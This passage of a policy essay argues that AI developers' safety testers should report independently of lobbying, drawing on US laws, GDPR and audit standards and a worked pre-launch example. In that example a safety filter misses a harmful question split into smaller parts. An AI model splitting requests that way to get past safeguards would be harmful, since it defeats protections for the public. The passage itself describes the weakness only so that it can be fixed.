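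Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel and the duty to inform staff of their rights, but thought the protections fell short overall. It is too early to judge their effect, since the attorney general's first annual summary of employees' reports is not due until January 2027. The protections also may not apply outside California. A tester in DeepMind's London office would probably have to rely on British whistleblowing law, as Paul Moore did when HBOS dismissed him.

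### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The changes brought it closer to California's act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the legislature adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

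From January 1, 2027, New York's act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to Davis Polk. Like SB 53, it would therefore reveal a transfer of testers to the lobbying department only if the company's framework showed which department they worked in. New York seems to protect whistleblowers mainly through its general labour law, which covers employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

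New York may eventually go further than California. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules under the RAISE Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department already requires banks and insurers to appoint a chief information security officer, who must report to the board in writing at least once a year. It could try to write a similar rule for AI developers, though they might argue that the act does not give it that power.

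### Federal orders and bills

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal SB 53, but an act of Congress that overrode state AI laws could remove even developers' current duty to describe their governance, without creating a federal one.

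According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on September 24, 2026, that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The account is thinly sourced and does not mention reporting lines. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before new members take their seats in January.

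A week earlier, 20 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), had asked Senate leaders, who were still working on a framework for AI, for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They mentioned whistleblower protection only as one of several further measures, and did not discuss whom a company's own testers should answer to. Outside auditors would make the public less dependent on those testers but would still need their records and cooperation.

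### The data protection officer

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required public bodies and many companies to appoint a data protection officer, who monitors how the organisation handles personal data. The employer must ensure that the officer "does not receive any instructions" about how to do this work, and may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may have other duties, as long as they do not create a conflict of interest.

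In February 2023, the EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as a conflict of interest. The data protection officer at X-FAB Dresden, a German chipmaker, also chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. The company removed him as data protection officer in 2017 at the request of the state's data protection authority. He sued, relying on a German law that allows such a removal only for just cause.

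The court held that a country may give officers this extra protection, as long as the protection does not keep someone in the job who cannot do it independently. An officer has a conflict of interest if his other duties include deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because he would then be checking his own decisions. National courts must judge this case by case. That June, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled against the officer, reasoning that a works council chairman helps decide which personal data the council requests and how it uses them.

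The officer's second job was representing the staff, which had nothing to do with sales or lobbying and which many people would consider a sign of independence from management. The test is whether the two jobs overlap, so it would also apply to an AI tester who designs a model's safeguards and then judges whether they work. It would not apply to someone who only tests, even if her manager spends his days lobbying, because the court examined the officer's own duties. The ban on instructions and the direct reporting line to top management would protect her more.

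Regulators have enforced the rule on conflicts. In 2020 the Belgian authority fined a telecoms company €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit. Two years later, Berlin's authority fined a retail group's subsidiary €525,000 because its officer managed two companies that processed data for it. An inspector can find both arrangements on an organisation chart, but pressure on an officer through a smaller bonus or exclusion from meetings leaves much less evidence.

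Twenty-five European authorities surveyed organisations and their data protection officers in 2023 and received more than 17,000 responses. Most officers said they had clear tasks and received no instructions on how to do them, but the authorities also found officers with too few resources, conflicting duties or no regular access to top management. Officers who had given in to pressure may not have wanted to admit it, and the survey did not test whether independent officers prevented more misuse of data.

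### The chief audit executive

The Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards, issued in 2024, took effect in January 2025. Under them, the chief audit executive reports directly to the board and must confirm to it at least once a year that the audit function is independent. The board keeps the powers over appointment, removal and private meetings described in the Institute's earlier position paper. It has less control over pay, on which it only gives senior management its views.

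Because the standards bind auditors and not boards, the Institute cannot make a board accept these conditions. If a board refuses one, the chief audit executive must explain how the refusal could harm the audit function's work.

One experiment suggests that reporting directly to the board can lead auditors to understate risk. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) asked 172 experienced internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud in a hypothetical company. When the risk was high, auditors who were to report it to the board's audit committee felt more personally threatened than those who were to report it to management, and they rated the risk lower. Auditors may expect a manager to correct a problem quietly, but expect a report to the board to cause a crisis and anger the manager. An AI tester who reports to the board but works for the head of lobbying every day could feel the same way. The auditors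 in the experiment faced no real consequences, so the result is a reason to combine access to the board with protection from the manager rather than to withhold access.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends internal audit as a way to meet Commitment 8, but acknowledges practical trade-offs. Auditors could check whether testers got the access and computing power the company promised. They would not replace the testers, whose findings form part of the release decision.

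### What a rule for AI testers could borrow

| Rule | Could a head of lobbying manage the testers? | Protection from punishment |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, though the provisions on risk culture discourage it | Listed only as a sign of a healthy culture, mainly for people who go to the authorities or the public |
| SB 53 | Yes, and the public learns of it only if the framework names the reporting line | Binding for covered employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the act |
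| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, unless the regulator adds a rule | Mainly general labour law |
| GDPR's rules, if they applied to testers | For administration at most | Binding for anything the officer does as part of the job |
| Audit standards, if they applied to testers | For administration at most | The board must authorise the head's removal |

SB 53 protects testers who report a grave danger or a breach of the law, whereas the GDPR protects data protection officers for doing their ordinary work. Testers need the GDPR's kind of protection more often, because most of their disputes will be about a caveat or one more week of testing. An AI rule could copy the GDPR's wording and forbid anyone to tell testers what to find or penalise them for their findings, while still leaving executives to decide whether to release the model.

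A legislator could follow the audit standards by giving the board power over appointment and removal and requiring yearly confirmation of independence. A board could not approve the dismissal of each of 90 testers, so its power would have to be limited to the head of testing, with the ban on penalties covering everyone else.

Neither model directly addresses a manager whose other duties conflict with the testers' work. The 2003 settlement with American investment banks addressed this kind of conflict by barring analysts from reporting to or through investment banking. The Commission could do the same for AI by adding lobbying and sales to the activities that the code's monitoring executive must not run. A company could still put its testers under the lobbying chief, but it would lose the presumption of compliance and have to justify the arrangement to the AI Office.

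## Reporting lines that AI developers could adopt

No law specifies where an AI developer's testers must report, so the developer can place them under research, policy, or legal and compliance. It can also have them report directly to the chief executive, or to both the chief executive and a board committee.

| Testers answer to | What the manager wants | Access to models and builders | Influence on the release | After an override |
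|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of research | A capable model, finished on time | Daily contact | Strong while the design can still change, weaker near launch | The manager may be the person who overrode them |
| Head of policy | Findings that suit the current campaign | Whatever research agrees to share | Depends on which warnings the policy chief passes on | The manager may not want a record that legislators could read |
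| Chief lawyer or compliance officer | No breach of the law and no lawsuits | Can demand documents, but may hear of plans late | Strong if a rule applies, weak otherwise | A record probably exists but may stay confidential |
| Chief executive | Growth of the whole company | As good as the chief executive insists on | Strong if the chief executive agrees | Directors hear only if the chief executive tells them |
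| Chief executive and board committee | The two may want different things | Needs a separate guarantee | Strong if directors ask questions | The committee hears directly |

A head of research can give safety testers everything they need to do good work, but has an obvious reason to want the tests to find no problems. A policy chief can give them less and also has a stake in the results.

A chief lawyer may resist pressure to meet a launch date better than a commercial or policy leader, because the lawyer would have to handle any lawsuit over a dangerous release. But a model could help a novice make progress towards a weapon even if the company had broken no rule, and legal staff would then have little to object to. Lawyers can also claim legal privilege over a finding, which may keep it from courts and regulators.

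Reporting directly to the chief executive removes the managers who might soften a warning on the way up. This works well as long as the chief executive wants to hear bad news. But a chief executive who has promised investors a launch date also controls the pay of the people who might delay it. The chief executive of HBOS would have had similar control over pay after Paul Moore left.

Dual reporting lets testers also report to the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. It also gives them two managers, who might issue conflicting orders unless each handles different subjects. Directors meet only a few times a year and may know little about training a model, so testers still need contact with the people who build it. Dual reporting still looks like the best of the five reporting lines for protecting a finding, but it is not enough on its own.

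### Who advises, who decides and who checks

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adapts practices from banking, aviation and nuclear power, and recommends that the managers who make risk decisions be different people from those who advise on them. A chief risk officer would be accountable for the process but would not own any of the risks. The paper also warns that managers at each level may filter out bad news.

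Anthropic does not clearly meet this standard. Its Responsible Scaling Officer helps decide on releases, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found it unclear whether the role belonged to the first or the second line of the three lines model.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, has proposed that AI developers adopt the three lines of defense model. In his *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), the chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Schuett advises companies against giving second-line duties to their existing safety, ethics, policy or governance teams because these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk, not because they have a conflict of interest. He would prefer that large companies expand their existing risk departments.

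That advice is hard to follow completely. Corporate risk departments mostly know about lawsuits and reputations, while the people who can tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen usually work in safety teams. A company would probably have to move some of those people into the risk department or form a new team that includes them.

Schuett (2023) also recommends a third line, internal audit, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the chief auditor tells it how far to trust that report. Auditors could ask why nobody ran a particular test, or sit in on the meeting where researchers interpret a worrying result. Schuett admits that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. In the earlier paper, he also conceded that there was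 no robust evidence for the three lines model, so his case rested largely on plausibility.

The scope of an audit also matters. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance. Governance audits cost the least and stay valid the longest, because committees change more slowly than models. But a company can have well-documented governance and still have poor safeguards. In 2017, attackers breached the credit bureau Equifax through a known flaw it had not fixed, even though it had risk registers and written procedures.

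Outside auditors could look at all three. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving them secure access to training processes, governance records, staff interviews and figures on how the company allocates computing power. Those figures would be especially useful here, since they could reveal that a testing team had too little computing power to find anything. The paper describes four levels of assurance and recommends the first as a starting point for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not feasible yet.

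Developers already use many of the necessary parts, but seldom together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared the published frameworks of 12 companies, whose median score for risk governance was 20%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score 75%. For example, OpenAI scored well for its Safety Advisory Group, and the Emirati company G42 for a risk committee of senior managers. The scores cover only the published frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

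### A split design

A developer could combine these ideas by dividing its safety staff into two groups. Safety engineers would stay with the people building the model, under the head of research, where they would design safeguards, test the model during training, and help fix the problems they find. A separate assurance team would assess their work and tell whoever decides on the release whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

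The assurance team could rerun only a sample of the engineers' tests, chosen without telling them in advance, and add tests of its own. It would see the engineers' raw results, including those from tests they had abandoned. Engineers could transfer into the team, but would wait perhaps a year before assessing anything they had helped to build. A similar wait before testers could join a product team would make them less tempted to please a product lead who might soon hire them.

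The head of assurance would report to both the chief executive and a board committee of directors from outside management. She would agree her timetable with the chief executive. The committee would appoint her and set her pay, and only it could remove her. She would set her staff's pay within a budget approved by the committee, and no executive from research, sales or policy would contribute to her staff's reviews.

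Her targets would not depend on launch dates, revenue or the progress of a bill. The committee would encourage leniency if it rewarded her for raising few false alarms, and exaggeration if it rewarded her for raising many alarms. It could instead ask outsiders to retest a few of her team's findings each year, both alarming and reassuring, and judge her on how many held up.

The company would guarantee the team access to each model at fixed points in training, including a version without refusals. It would also guarantee computing power as a share of what the company uses to develop the model, because a fixed number of hours would allow less and less testing as models grew. The guarantee would have to cover timing as well, since computing power that becomes available a month after launch is of little use. Any time limit on the team's work would start only when the team had the model and the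 tools it needed. Otherwise the people building the model could use up the team's time by delivering late.

The head of assurance would have the final say over the wording of her team's reports. Anyone affected could comment in writing and point out factual errors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar rule for outside audits, letting companies correct facts without unduly influencing conclusions. An executive who still disagreed could attach a reply. Lawyers and security staff could remove dangerous details or trade secrets from the public version, but they would have to mark each cut, and the committee would always receive the full text.

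Policy staff could quote the finished report, ask the team to explain it, and suggest questions to study. They could not edit it or decide which studies went ahead. If they summarised a finding for a legislature, the head of assurance would check the summary for accuracy.

The chief executive could still override her, but he would have to write down which finding he was overriding, why, and what safeguards he was relying on. The committee would receive this record at least 48 hours before the release and could stop the release. The override would lapse after, say, 60 days unless he renewed it, so that a hurried decision did not become permanent by neglect.

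The head of assurance would also log refusals earlier in the process, such as when she asked for a version of the model and did not get it, or when an executive cancelled one of her studies. The committee would see the log each month.

The split has drawbacks. The two teams will duplicate some work, and the engineers may come to see the assurance team as inspectors to be managed. Each team may also assume that the other has checked something when neither has. An internal auditor, or an outside one at a small company, could look for such gaps and check that the guarantees hold.

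### A worrying result one week before launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next Thursday. It has asked 40 people with no laboratory experience to plan a harmless procedure that stands in for one step in making a pathogen. Half could use the model with its safeguards on, and the other half could use only a search engine. The graders finished today and accepted 9 of the 20 plans made with the model and 4 of the 20 made without it.

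The result is worrying but not conclusive. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 9% of the time.

In a policy-led reporting line, a tester's manager might work for a policy chief who is fighting a licensing bill that legislators will vote on in ten days. The tester drafts a sentence saying that novices succeeded more often with the model and that her team could not rule out meaningful help. Her manager points out that the difference is not statistically significant, which is true, and asks her to begin with that. By Monday, the report says that the study "found no statistically significant increase", and the numbers are in an appendix.

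The executives who approve releases read the first page and approve this release. Nobody has overridden anything, so the board has no reason to ask questions. A larger study could settle the matter, but the policy chief wants to spend that quarter's budget on other things. If the company had supported the bill, the same office might have told legislators, just as truthfully, that the model more than doubled novices' success.

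A conscientious policy chief might do much better. He could call the chief executive that evening and get the launch postponed before a committee could meet. But the outcome would then depend on his character, and perhaps on the bill's progress.

Under the split design, the tester reports the problem to the head of assurance and the safety engineers the same afternoon. The engineers read the transcripts and find that the filter catches direct questions but misses the same question broken into several small parts. They improve it over the weekend. The assurance team has time to try the new filter on a few dozen conversations, which is enough to show that it helps but not how much.

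On Monday the head of assurance reports the numbers, the 9% figure and the repair. She recommends either waiting two weeks for a second group of 40 volunteers or launching on time with answers on advanced biology switched off. The policy chief objects that the draft's phrase "more than doubled" sounds more certain than 13 successes justify. She agrees and removes it. He also wants the numbers moved to an appendix, but she refuses.

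The chief executive can accept either option, or he may decide to launch on Thursday with nothing switched off because he believes rival models already give as much help. He would then have to write down his reasons, and the committee would receive them and her report by Tuesday. The directors might agree with him, and they might also ask whether anyone had tested the rival models in the same way.

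Suppose he chooses the restricted launch, and the team repeats the study on the original filter to learn how serious the problem was. Across both studies, there were 17 successes in 40 with the model and 7 in 40 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only a little over 1% of the time, or somewhat more often given that the team extended the study because of the first result. The company has good reason to keep the restriction until the new filter passes the same test.

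The second group could easily have shown no difference. The company would then have annoyed its biology customers for two weeks over a false alarm. A company that uses the split design should expect this occasionally.

### Shares and founders

AI developers often pay staff partly in shares, which gives testers a financial stake in the company regardless of who manages them. This stake can encourage caution. Schuett points out that Alphabet lost 9% of its market value, about $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. A tester who owned $1 million of Alphabet shares would have lost about $90,000.

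Shares reflect only the harm that falls on shareholders. Suppose a tester owns $2 million of shares in the developer and expects a delay to cut their value by 1%, or $20,000. She also thinks that releasing the model now has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that cuts the share price by 30%, which is an expected loss of $6,000 (0.01 × 0.3 × $2 million). Her shares therefore give her a reason to favour the release, even if the disaster would kill people who own no shares.

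A company could pay its assurance staff in cash and have them sell their company shares when they join. If the company is private and its shares are hard to sell, it could instead exchange them for a cash sum fixed on the day the employee joins. The same rule would need to cover directors on the committee. This would be expensive, and some good testers would refuse to give up shares they expected to rise sharply. Applying the rule only to the head of assurance and those who sign reports might be enough. No pay scheme can remove the pressure of working among colleagues who stand to become rich if the launch goes well.

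A founder who controls the board is a harder problem. The split design relies on directors who are willing to oppose the chief executive, and a founder with most of the votes, like Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, can replace them. Even directors with full legal authority may lose a dispute with the chief executive. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because some members felt that he had withheld information and lied to them. After an outcry inside and outside the company, he returned and several directors had to leave. Schuett notes that many details are not public, and that nobody can tell what an internal audit function would have changed.

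The company could give the head of assurance a fixed term of perhaps five years and announce publicly if she left early. At a company whose founder cannot be outvoted, though, the main benefit would be the written record, because a founder who overrides a warning in writing knows that a court or regulator may later read the decision.

### Small companies and slower releases

A developer with 30 employees cannot support a separate assurance team, and if its models are far from any dangerous threshold, it probably doesn't need one. A small company with a powerful model could put one person in charge of assurance, hire outside testers to work for her, and have her report directly to one director who is not part of management.

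An AI developer might build up an internal audit team gradually, as the British online bank Monzo did. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Monzo outsourced all its internal audit work in 2018, later split it between outsiders and its own staff, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. Outsourcing is riskier for an AI developer, which would have to show outsiders its most sensitive systems. The developer could limit what they see, but then they could vouch for less. When the research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence.

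Larger companies may worry more about delay. By one estimate from 2024, a major new model appeared roughly every 110 days. Even a rapid internal audit takes six to eight weeks, or about 40% to 50% of that time. OpenAI's risk assessment of GPT-4 had already taken up part of a six-month safety effort. Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in the assessment, and that fixing them could have added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay might also have been in the company's interest, because rushed releases can be expensive.

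Auditors can avoid much of this delay by examining the testing process between releases and leaving individual models to the assurance team. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends doing most of the work before the final training run, partly because safeguards take a long time to build and partly because commercial pressure is lower then. In the invented case, a small trial on an earlier version of the model might have exposed the weak filter two months before launch, when fixing it would have caused no delay. Some findings will still come late, since a model can gain unpredicted abilities near the end of training.

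### Agreements that stop staff from speaking

A direct reporting line to the board is of limited use to a tester who fears her contract forbids using it. AI developers have good reasons to want confidentiality agreements to protect secrets, since a full report on weapons risks could itself be dangerous. Non-disparagement agreements forbid criticism even when it reveals no secret.

Staff at Google DeepMind have petitioned the company to remove a non-disparagement clause that applies after they leave, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which draws on a Washington Post report. Google said that it did not plan to enforce the clause against former staff and had always encouraged open discussion of safety. By early November 2026 it had begun omitting the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. One employee concluded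 that an unenforceable clause could only be there "to basically intimidate people". It might equally be an old clause that nobody had deleted, but a tester deciding whether to speak would have to guess why it was still there.

Google would lose little by cancelling the old clauses if it does not intend to use them. Anthropic has already promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Confidentiality agreements could stay, as long as they explicitly allowed staff to take anything to the board committee, regulators and accredited auditors. Schuett suggests that internal auditors receive such complaints, since they are independent of management but can still keep a dangerous secret inside the company.

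### What needs outside enforcement

A company can adopt most of the split design on its own by deciding where the engineers sit in the organization, how much computing power the testers get and who may edit their reports. It can also reverse these decisions. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers and government agencies fuller versions of its publications.

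So the protections that matter most in a dispute need someone outside the company to enforce them:

- a ban on punishing testers for their findings
- a ban on contracts that stop staff from taking concerns to regulators
- public notice when a company removes its head of assurance or changes whom she reports to
- an obligation to keep override records and early drafts, and to show them to a regulator on request
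- freedom for outside testers to publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

None of the 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had committed to the last of these. A company could bind itself without waiting for new laws by writing the whole design into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow.

Outside auditors also need supervision, since the company they examine usually chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. The new body would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

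Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning something weaker. OpenAI said on September 15 that the three companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies had not said how it would enforce these standards.

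The companies modeled their authority on FINRA, but FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and it answers to the SEC. The companies had originally wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. An authority without legal powers could still publicly name members that failed an audit, and large customers might refuse to buy from them, though a member that disliked a ruling could presumably resign.

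According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the planners of the AI safety organization that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were working to set up did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments. They were also still debating whether the organization should test models itself. Some people in the industry feared that it would make it harder for smaller competitors to enter the market, which is a reasonable worry when three of the largest companies write the rules.

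The reported plans for an AI safety standards body do not mention whom a company's own testers should answer to. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, confirmed the company's involvement, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Lobbying chiefs normally speak about plans like this, but if their departments also negotiate the standards, they are unlikely to suggest one that would take safety testers away from them. Outside directors or the companies' own testers could propose such a standard instead. A modest first version would require each member to publish annually who appoints, pays and can dismiss the head of its assurance team.
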